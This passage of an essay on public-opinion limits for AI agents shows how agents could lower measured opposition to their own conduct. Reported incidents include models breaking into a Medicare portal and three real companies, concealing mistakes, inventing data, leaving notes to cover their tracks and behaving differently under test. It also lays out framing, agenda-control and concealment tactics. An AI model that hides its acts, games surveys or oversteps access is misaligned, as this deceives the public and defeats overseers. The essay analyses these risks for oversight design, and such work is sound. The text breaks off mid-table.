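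The essay's main example is a politician whose AI suggests that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A staff member, a think-tank report and messages from constituents all seem to confirm it, but AI has written or influenced much of what they say. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. It may never have to state a falsehood, because misleading the politician with true statements could be enough.

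If this picture is right, every number in the estimate changes. The agents would reach people who never use an assistant, through their colleagues and what they read. Trust would make the effect larger, and repetition would make it last. Rivals would matter less because the AI would help decide which of their arguments people see.

The essay relies on strong assumptions to reach its conclusion. Its AIs are far more capable than today's, try hard to persuade people of particular falsehoods, and face no countermeasures. It mostly considers AIs that work together, though it doubts that competing AIs would be in a position to expose each other's lies. Its evidence that people resist correction comes from historical analogies, such as tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. It gives no measurements of an AI influencing people through several channels at once. It also focuses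 on government officials, who depend on advisers more than most voters do when judging an AI practice.

A more modest argument does not depend on AI being powerful or disloyal. Even a persuader no better than a competent canvasser could matter if a developer can run millions of copies, because a small effect is decisive when opinion is near the limit. This argument still requires a large audience, a survey that comes before the effect fades, and rivals who reach fewer of the same people. The sceptics are right only if at least one of those conditions fails or opinion is far from the limit. In the example of private messages, opinion is far from the limit, and the sceptics have the stronger case for agents like today's. If opinion were at 51%, they would have to show that the effect is close to zero, and their evidence is much too imprecise for that. A random sample of 3,500 adults has a margin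 of error of about 1.7 points either way, so two such surveys could not reliably detect a fall of 1.5 points.

### Public opinion while chatbot use grew

Concern about AI rose in the United States as chatbots spread. It might have fallen if talking to AI made people more accepting of it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% when Pew first asked in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. The survey also found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

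The change among adults under 30 is the most striking because they use chatbots more than older people do. *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Anadolu, 2026) gives Pew's figures for 2021, 2024 and 2026, and *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* (Tynes) gives the 2025 figure.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited | 31% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
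| Adults of all ages who use ChatGPT | not yet released | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Concern among the young rose by eight points in each of the last two years. In the example of private messages, the agents need a shift of the same size in the opposite direction. Opinion about AI can evidently move that far in a year, at least in one age group, without anyone trying to move it. Agents trying to lower opposition would first have to overcome any such trend.

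Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and 18% of adults had used it when Pew first asked in 2023. Much of the older group's concern therefore developed before most of them had any experience of chatbots.

These figures make it unlikely that ordinary chatbot use is winning the public over to AI, but they don't measure what deliberate persuasion would do. Most people use chatbots for searches and work, and as far as anyone knows, the companies have not instructed the chatbots to defend AI in every conversation. There is also no comparison group of Americans who saw the same news about jobs and AI incidents but didn't use chatbots. If that news raised concern by five points and conversations with AI lowered it by 1.5, Pew would record a rise of 3.5, and nobody could detect the effect of the conversations from that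 total.

People can also be concerned about AI without opposing a particular act. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health, which matches the general trend. Any limit set by public opinion would depend on people's answers about particular acts, which can stay favourable while the general mood gets worse. All of these surveys are American, so the trend elsewhere may differ.

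### Pressure on individuals

An AI agent may not need to change public opinion if it can influence the few people who administer the limit, such as those who word the survey or decide which acts it covers. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, reported that an AI agent had published a blog post attacking him by name after he rejected its code. It is unclear how far the agent's owner encouraged this.

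The incident is no evidence of an effect on public opinion, or even of successful pressure on one person. But the reach calculation is not reassuring here, because an agent that wants a survey question reworded has to hold the attention of only one official, whose job may well include reading what it sends.

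## Framing and agenda control

The wording of a survey question can change the result even when people's views stay the same, and opinion on an act goes unmeasured if no question asks about it. AI agents already help frame issues and choose which ones to raise when they summarise news, answer questions or draft consultations. They could therefore lower measured opposition to their own acts without the open persuasion that the chatbot experiments tested.

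Framing means changing how people judge a matter by choosing how to describe it or which aspect to stress. Political scientists distinguish two kinds. Equivalence framing uses different words for the same facts, as when a doctor speaks of a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Emphasis framing gives one true aspect of a matter more attention than the others.

### Equivalent descriptions and selective emphasis

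The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of equivalence framing in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

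| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die | 22% |

Both certain options leave 200 people alive, and the two gambles are also the same. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the descriptions are equivalent, because many readers take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he added the word "exactly" to a similar problem, the effect disappeared.

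An agent that describes its own pricing can choose its wording in the same way. If it raises the price for 30% of customers, it can report just as accurately that 70% pay no more than before.

Emphasis framing can change opinion substantially by drawing attention to one consideration over another. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether a hate group should be free to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question opened with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. Both were good reasons, so the difference does not necessarily mean that respondents were confused. News reports can have a similar effect. In 1997 Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television stories about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the story about free speech were more tolerant of the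 Klan than those who saw the story about public disorder.

An agent that summarises news chooses what to emphasise in every story. In a story about AI agents that read messages, it could lead with the frauds those agents caught or with the customers who paid more, and both summaries would pass a fact check.

### Two fair questions, two verdicts

Survey researchers have known for over eighty years that small changes of wording can turn a majority into a minority. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which comparable samples of Americans answered one of two questions about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing the speeches and forbidding them are the same in practice, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and some people who would not allow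 the speeches were reluctant to forbid them.

Mentioning a policy's possible harm can change poll answers even more. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center found that 25% of Americans opposed military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 48% opposed it.

In the example of private messages, a survey could ask either of these questions:

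- Should companies be allowed to have AI agents read customers' private messages when setting prices?
- Should the law forbid companies to have AI agents read customers' private messages when setting prices?

Neither question is misleading, and a reader would have trouble saying which is fairer. If 58% answered no to the first question and the gap were the same 16 points as in Rugg's experiment, 42% would answer yes to the second. The limit doesn't specify whether opposing an act means refusing to allow it or wanting a law against it.

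Adding a "no opinion" box, which looks like a courtesy to respondents, also helps the agents by lowering measured opposition. If the first question included one and one in six opponents ticked it, measured opposition would fall from 58% to about 48%.

A regulator could average away the random scatter among 20 survey designs, but not these gaps. A harsh word in a question pushes the answers the same way each time, so repeating the question with a larger sample only measures the slanted figure more precisely.

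### What people think about

Agenda control is influence over which questions the public considers and which it is asked. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied the first kind of influence during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that reached the town. Media emphasis on the major issues correlated at 0.97 with the importance the voters gave them.

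When news coverage matches public concerns, editors might be following their audience, or both might be following events. In a 1982 study, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested whether coverage influences viewers by inserting extra stories about particular problems into a week of television newscasts. Viewers who saw more stories about a problem generally came to think it more important.

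When someone asks an AI assistant for the week's AI news, the assistant chooses stories for that person as an editor would. It might repeatedly leave out stories about AI systems reading people's messages, and each omission would be easy to defend because there is always a bigger story. Users might still oppose this message reading if a pollster asked them about it, but they would be less likely to complain or call for a poll. Where limits start from complaints, this could be enough to prevent one.

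This worry arose with search engines before chatbots. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite experiments from 2015 in which biased search results shifted voting preferences by up to 80% in some demographic groups, though the typical effect was smaller. They extend the research to devices that answer questions. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) argue that the search terms an engine suggests can also shift opinions. This conference paper, from the same institute, is weak evidence on its own, but the mechanism could plausibly apply to an assistant that ends each answer by suggesting what to ask next.

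### Which acts anyone gets to oppose

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who look only at who wins open disputes miss much of how power works. A group also has power if it can confine public decisions to matters that do not threaten it. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a professor who intends to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but keeps quiet, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to stand alone, so an observer would see no conflict.

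If nobody polls the public about an act, opposition to it is unknown rather than 0%. There is no figure to compare with the threshold, so the limit needs a separate rule for such acts. If that rule allows acts until a survey shows that people oppose them, whoever chooses which topics to poll has a great deal of power.

Suppose a firm's agents perform 1,000 kinds of act, most adults would oppose 100 of them, and the regulator can afford to poll 200 a year. If the regulator picks 200 at random, the survey will include 20 of the 100 on average. If the agents pick the 200 and can predict the answers, they can leave out all 100, and the firm can truthfully announce that the public accepts every act in the survey. A rule that forbids acts until a survey has cleared them would remove the benefit of leaving acts out. But at 200 a year, the last of the harmless acts would wait five years, so the firm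 would have a strong case for exceptions.

Whoever drafts a consultation also decides whether to ask about a practice as a whole or step by step. Suppose the 58% of adults who oppose message reading object to different steps. Of all adults, 20% object only to storing the messages, 20% only to searching them, and 18% only to using the results in pricing. If the consultation asked about the whole practice, 58% would oppose it. If it asked about each step separately, no more than 20% would oppose any of them, and agents allowed to take each step could carry out the whole practice. An agent drafting the consultation could defend the split as making the questions clearer. Combining proposals can also hide opposition, for example by putting message reading in a package with fraud protection, which most people want.

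Landemore proposes a global consultation in which AI models would write a first draft for citizens to correct. Citizens can strike out a bad proposal, but they are less likely to notice a missing one, especially if it concerns a practice they have never heard of.

### Shaping what people want

Steven Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's view of power was too narrow, because they still looked for grievances that someone had kept out of politics. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that power can also prevent grievances by shaping what people want. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both with badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law against the pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel. According to Crenson, the company had little need to take part in the argument because its reputation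 kept the issue from coming up.

Lukes assumes that people would rather not breathe polluted air, whether or not they have asked for clean air. This kind of assumption is easy to accept for pollution but harder for most other issues. Critics object that it lets an observer overrule what people say they want. Any estimate of what people would oppose after reflection carries a similar risk.

In the case of message reading, power of this kind would lead customers to regard individual prices as an ordinary convenience, so even a perfect survey would find little opposition. An assistant that handles someone's shopping for years could have this effect by making the practice feel normal. Nobody has run an experiment that long, and the nearest evidence comes from tools that finish people's sentences.

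### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, including in politics and law. A writing assistant can influence them without arguing, by suggesting a few words that they accept or ignore.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed that a slanted AI writing assistant can change its users' opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

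Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in Science Advances in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, attitudes in the assistant group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than among those who wrote alone.

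A five-point scale spans four points, so half a point is an eighth of its range, or about 12 points on the 0–100 scales used in the chatbot experiments. Because the questions and participants differed, this comparison shows only that the effect is of the same order of magnitude as the effect of a conversation with a chatbot.

The list of arguments moved people less than the assistant did, which counts against the view that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it. Or the suggestions may simply keep one side's points at the front of their minds. This last explanation best fits the finding that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments could not identify the mechanism.

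In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views weeks before writing about one of four subjects. An AI writing assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on fracking and votes for convicted criminals, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

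Warning participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not measurably reduce the shift in their views. By contrast, the notice that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved attitude change in open conversations with a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the warnings that implied a hostile source said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party people opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that stressing how often an AI is wrong, instead of how often it is right, made people less likely to follow its wrong suggestions in a medical task.

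Whether a warning works may depend on what people can do with it. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can discount its arguments, and someone who knows that a diagnosis may be wrong can look at the case again. But a writer who has already used a phrase the AI suggested, or just read it while looking for the next word, has no separate argument to discount. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would work better beside each suggestion.

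The study measured attitudes only in the short term, and the researchers had deliberately slanted the assistants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. That would require many people to write about the subject. Few have any reason to write about how agents set prices, but people who answer a public consultation do, and regulators hear from them.

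### Whether models already favour AI

A slant does not have to be deliberate. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a tendency to rate AI above comparable things.

In their first experiment, the researchers asked 100 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, and requested five ranked recommendations for each. None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, where its average position was 1.2. Nearly every list of start-up ideas or subjects to study included it, compared with 41% of investment lists. There is no correct rate to compare these figures with, and the researchers asked for the best or most promising current options, which tends to bring up AI.

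The second experiment used a better benchmark, actual salaries. Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,004 US job records, half for AI jobs and half for other jobs matched by occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped titles within 495 matched pairs and kept all other details the same. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

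The title swap resembles a framing experiment with a model as the subject, except that the two descriptions are not equivalent. A different title can indicate different work, so some increase was reasonable, but the models added much more than the records justified.

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were 28% higher than those for similar computing programmes, in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. General enthusiasm for technology is therefore a less likely explanation. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the credential experiments.

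Trabelsi and colleagues measured advice and numerical estimates, but did not ask the models about limits on AI or test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. A model could overrate AI salaries and still describe the case for restricting agents fairly. They cite an earlier survey-based study by Ljubisa Bojic and colleagues in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people did towards artificial general intelligence. That study is closer to the subject, but it still concerns attitudes towards a technology rather than towards rules limiting it.

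The finding is most relevant to consultations, which often ask people to weigh benefits against harms. If a model drafting the background material overstated the jobs or savings from AI agents by 10%, the public would weigh real harms against inflated benefits, even though nobody intended it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the slant may come from enthusiastic training data, from instructions telling models that they are AI assistants, or from training that rewards agreeable answers, but they have not tested these explanations.

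### Competing frames

Most of the classic experiments gave people only one frame, whereas in politics they usually hear both sides. In 2004, James Druckman tested how much this matters, using the disease problem and others like it. The framing effect largely disappeared when participants read one version followed by the opposite one, or discussed the problem with people who had read the opposite one. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced the effect less. Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both considerations about the rally tended to choose the side that fitted their general values.

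A public that hears about message reading from privacy campaigners as well as from the agents should be fairly hard to sway by framing. But in experiments that Druckman ran with Dennis Chong (2010), people who met competing messages days or weeks apart tended to give most weight to the latest one, because the earlier one had faded. Whoever speaks to people just before a survey therefore still has an advantage, even when critics have an equal say over the year.

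Competition also requires opponents who know what to answer. Campaigners can reply to an advertisement, but they can't see the phrases an assistant suggests to someone drafting a comment at home, or rebut a news summary that omits the subject. Lively public debate doesn't change the wording of a survey question either, and each respondent reads that question alone. Americans argued a good deal about democracy and its enemies in 1940, yet the word "forbid" still made a difference of 16 points among Rugg's respondents. Stating the main argument on each side in the question would help, but somebody has to choose those arguments, just as somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing papers that citizens read before they deliberate.

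### Without a neutral wording

The other objection is that every question has some wording and every summary leaves something out, so it makes no sense to accuse agents of departing from a neutral frame. This is correct up to a point, since a question worded with "allow" is no more neutral than one worded with "forbid".

Some wordings are still better than others. A survey about "personalised offers" doesn't tell respondents that agents read private messages, so their answers are not about that practice. Pollsters can test for this by asking respondents afterwards what they think they were being asked to permit. Both of the longer questions about message reading would pass this test, but they could still produce opposite results.

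Because no wording is neutral, opposition to an act is better thought of as a range than as a single figure. Suppose pollsters test several defensible wordings, each on a separate random sample. If opposition runs from 59% to 75%, the limit forbids the act whichever wording the regulator adopts. If it runs from 42% to 58%, the choice of wording determines whether the act is forbidden, which is a reason to keep that choice away from the agents and the firms that run them. The survey can't settle these cases, so whoever writes the limit has to decide in advance whether agents may do something that a majority won't allow and a majority won't forbid.

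## Selective visibility of what the agents do

Even if a regulator polls people about every act with fairly worded questions, their answers depend on what they have heard. In the example of private messages, 65% of adults who knew of the practice opposed it, compared with 30% of those who did not. Anyone who controls what the public hears about the agents can therefore change measured opposition without altering the survey or arguing with anyone.

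Selective visibility means controlling which of the agents' acts people learn about, and when. It differs from leaving an act off the questionnaire. Here the survey asks about message reading, but many respondents first learn of the practice from the question.

### Hiding an act without lying

A firm or its agents can keep an act out of sight in at least six ways.

| Form | How it might work with private messages |
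| --- | --- |
| Secrecy | The firm never mentions that its agents read messages |
| Delay | The firm announces the practice a week after the annual survey |
| Burying | One line about message reading appears in a report on 400 practices |
| Technical description | The firm writes that its agents "use communications-derived signals in price optimisation" |
| One-sided publicity | Customers who get a discount are told why, and customers who pay more hear nothing |
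| Moving the act | The agents read the messages through a small partner company that no journalist follows |

None of these methods requires a false statement, so a rule that agents must be truthful would not prevent them. A firm that delays disclosure, buries it or words it in technical language can even say that it disclosed the practice. These methods may also last longer than secrecy, which a single leak can end. If a journalist finds message reading disclosed on page 212 of last year's report, an editor may see no story in it because the firm has already published it.

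Outsiders often can't tell whether someone made an act hard to see on purpose. OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it had often held back reports of misbehaving models until it could combine several, or added them to the documents it publishes with new models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A company might do this for convenience, but the public still learns of the incidents late and all at once.

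Agents' activity can also go unseen without anyone intending to hide it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Few people were likely to notice the posts there, whatever led the agents to the site. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters had reported it.

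### How awareness alone can lift the limit

If *a* is the share of adults who know that agents read messages, measured opposition is

65*a* + 30(1 − *a*) = 30 + 35*a* per cent.

With awareness at 80%, this gives the original 58%. If awareness falls to 50% and opposition within each group stays the same, the result is

0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 30 = 47.5%,

and the practice becomes permissible. Every ten-point fall in awareness lowers opposition by 3.5 points, and the limit lapses once awareness drops below about 57%.

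People rarely forget a controversial practice in such numbers, so the more realistic danger is a new practice that few have heard of yet. When nobody knows of it, opposition is 30% and the limit allows it. The agents then only have to slow the growth of awareness. If awareness grows by five points a month, opposition passes 50% in the twelfth month. If vague descriptions halve that rate, opposition doesn't pass 50% until the twenty-third month, almost a year later.

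The formula attributes the whole 35-point gap between the groups to knowledge, but the groups may differ in other ways too. If knowledge accounts for only half the gap, a fall in awareness from 80% to 50% lowers opposition by 0.3 × 17.5 = 5.25 points, to 52.75%, and the limit still holds. A regulator could estimate the real effect by telling a random half of the survey respondents how the practice works before asking their opinion.

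Disclosure can also lower opposition. Suppose agents scan messages only for signs of fraud, and no employee ever sees them. Of the people who know this, 35% object. Of those who don't, 60% object, because they imagine staff reading their mail. If 20% of adults know the details, opposition is

0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 60 = 55%,

and the limit forbids the scanning. If the firm explains it well enough for 80% to know, opposition falls to 40% and the limit allows it. This is a good result, since people were objecting to something the agents do not do.

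A firm that uses AI agents for both fraud scanning and pricing has reason to explain the scanning at length and say little about the pricing. People would then know more about the acts that look better on inspection than about those that look worse. Even if each announcement were accurate, the public would have too favourable a picture of the agents as a whole.

### Why a fall in opposition is ambiguous

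When opposition to a practice falls from 58% to 47.5%, the agents may have improved their conduct, or people may have stopped hearing about it. To help tell these apart, researchers could measure the share of adults who know of the practice, and someone independent of the firm could count how often it happens.

| What happened | Adults who know of the practice | Opposition among them | Independent count of messages read without permission |
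| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information dried up | Falls from 80% to 50% | Stays at 65% | No change |
| Agents began asking permission | Stays at 80% | Falls from 65% to about 52% | Falls |
| A campaign won people over | Stays at 80% | Falls from 65% to about 52% | No change |

Public awareness of the agents' misconduct may fall because the agents behave better and make less news, or because a campaign to hide the misconduct has succeeded. A regulator needs a count of the misconduct to tell which has happened, and should worry about falling awareness mainly when the count has not fallen too.

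Pollsters would have to ask whether respondents have heard of the practice before describing it, since the description would give them the knowledge being tested. They could also ask about an invented practice. If 10% claim to have heard of something that doesn't exist, the true share who have heard of message reading is probably lower than the reported share.

An independent count is harder to get. When OpenAI published six incidents in September 2026, it warned that they did not show how often its models misbehave. Counting disclosures also makes companies that disclose less look better. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described Google as one of the only AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google had known of the incidents for about seven weeks before it confirmed a lapse, and a ranking by disclosed lapses would have made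 it look better than it should have during that time.

Public registers of incidents have the same problem, because they can't include what nobody has reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one. Its entry on the wiki episode, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), is dated two days after the researchers published their findings. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions more than 18,000 messages, while the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts, though the two numbers may not cover the same things.

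The researchers could make their own count because the wiki had kept its edit history, which they used to rebuild deleted pages. Agents that read private messages would leave no such public trace. An outside auditor would need the firm's logs, or would have to set up test customers and see whether the customers' private messages changed the prices they were offered.

### Who held the information in 2026

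Two cases from 2026 show how much the public's knowledge of an incident depends on the few people who learn of it first. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model was looking for figures on government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding them and broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had not authorised this and found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

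Emails tabled in the Australian parliament, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, four weeks later, on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff opened the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it later that month.

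OpenAI says it found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It had begun that review after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. This suggests OpenAI had been waiting for a fuller account.

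Partial information proved unreliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but in its public statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more from its review between the two statements. But a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September had already repeated the earlier version, while the agency was still checking its logs against the company's account.

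Once the government knew about the incident, it also wanted a say in when the public would find out. Information Age quotes a text message in which the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. A regulator that runs an opinion limit may have similar reasons to prefer silence, especially if it failed to notice an incident on its own.

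During this period, in August, JWS Research found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. OpenAI was learning of the Medicare breach that same month, but nobody outside the company could have taken it into account. The question was about AI in general, so the news might have changed the answers only slightly. A limit based on that survey would still have reflected what people thought before they heard of the breach.

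In May, a firm called Irregular ran a cybersecurity test on Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini was instructed to retrieve data from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and someone had left the test's internet connection open by mistake. The model guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In two other runs, it found login details in public files and used them to get into two more companies' systems. Irregular told Google in late July, and The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September.

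Google said the incident did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered its mistake. It also said that it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), that its safety checks had worked as intended. Other observers thought breaking into three real companies was serious whether or not the model stopped. Google may have been right about the harm, but it had an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody else could publicly dispute its judgement until a newspaper intervened.

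The companies delayed these disclosures. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Gemini or the model in Australia tried to hide what it had done, or that either company timed its announcement to influence a poll. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

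There is some evidence that models also conceal what they do. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe models that aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training, and others that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. These models were hiding things from their developer within a task, not from the public, but if they succeeded, the developer would have nothing to disclose. Some models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. According to Google, Gemini broke into the companies while it believed they were part of the exercise and stopped when it recognised that they were real. An auditor who relied only on tests could therefore judge the agents' conduct to be better or worse than it ordinarily is.

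### What a duty to disclose could cover

If firms had to publish everything their agents do, nobody could read it all, and some of it would do harm. A log of agents reading messages would contain the messages. A report of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, which is why OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is to report flaws it finds in other people's software to the vendors and maintainers. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, and publishing that much would make the important cases hard to find.

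These are good objections to publishing raw records, but they don't justify silence about what the agents do. People can judge message reading without seeing any messages if they know how many customers it affects and how many pay more because of it. Security is a reason to withhold the method of a break-in until someone has fixed the flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that it happened, particularly once the system can no longer be reached. Services Australia took its portal offline on 15 September, but the public waited more than a week to hear why.

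When there is too much information to follow, someone has to select what gets seen, and it matters who does. Under the framework OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag an incident, but the company decides whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. Complex cases generally include those involving outside parties, so a breach like the one in Australia could have no publication deadline. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice in such cases, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately.

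Existing law does little to inform the public. Fortune (2026) found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to the authorities, not the public, and that thousands of posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly count as either. An opinion limit depends on what ordinary adults know, so a confidential report doesn't change measured opposition.

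Deadlines like these also start when the company becomes aware of an incident. If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard by about 17 August instead of 10 September. But the deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before the company became aware, and a company that monitored its agents less would have taken even longer to notice. A workable duty would have to cover monitoring as well as reporting. It would also require a company that withholds something to give an outside body its reason and the date that reason expires.

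All of these rules deal with things that go wrong. A firm whose agents read private messages to set prices could meet every deadline and never mention the practice, because the agents would be doing what the firm built them to do. For an opinion limit, firms would also have to report their agents' ordinary conduct, including what kinds of things the agents do, how often, and who gains and who loses. They would have to publish this before the survey, in words that a customer can follow.

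## When changing the public's mind is legitimate

Agents that start asking customers' permission before reading their messages have earned a lower level of opposition. Agents that fill the survey with synthetic respondents have falsified it. The difficult cases lie in between, where the agents go on reading messages as before and people sincerely stop objecting. If opposition really has fallen from 58% to 49%, anyone who wants to keep the ban must explain why the new figure should not count. One argument has three steps:

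1. An opinion limit has authority because it expresses people's own judgement of what the agents do.
2. If the agents produced that judgement themselves, by means that the people judging them would reject, it is not those people's own judgement in the sense that gives the limit its authority.
3. A fall in opposition that the agents obtained in this way therefore does not license what they do.

The argument does not settle which rule should apply instead. The earlier 58% may also have come from manipulation, for instance if a rival firm spread a false story that the agents forward messages to employers. Opposition based on a rival's lies is no more people's own view than acceptance based on the agents' lies, so how opinion was changed matters more than who changed it. The agents still deserve closer scrutiny than most, because they benefit when opposition falls, talk to many of the people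 who judge them and have information that nobody else has.

### Judgement or protection from harm

A critic could argue that the limit exists only to prevent harm and has nothing to do with authority. On this view, opposition counts because people tend to object to acts that hurt them, and some of the verdicts would be different.

| How opposition fell below 50% | If the limit expresses people's judgement | If the limit only prevents harm |
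| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents tricked people into accepting a harmful practice | The ban stays | The ban stays |
| Agents tricked people into accepting a harmless practice | The ban stays | The ban can go |
| Honest argument won people over to a harmful practice | The ban goes | The ban stays |

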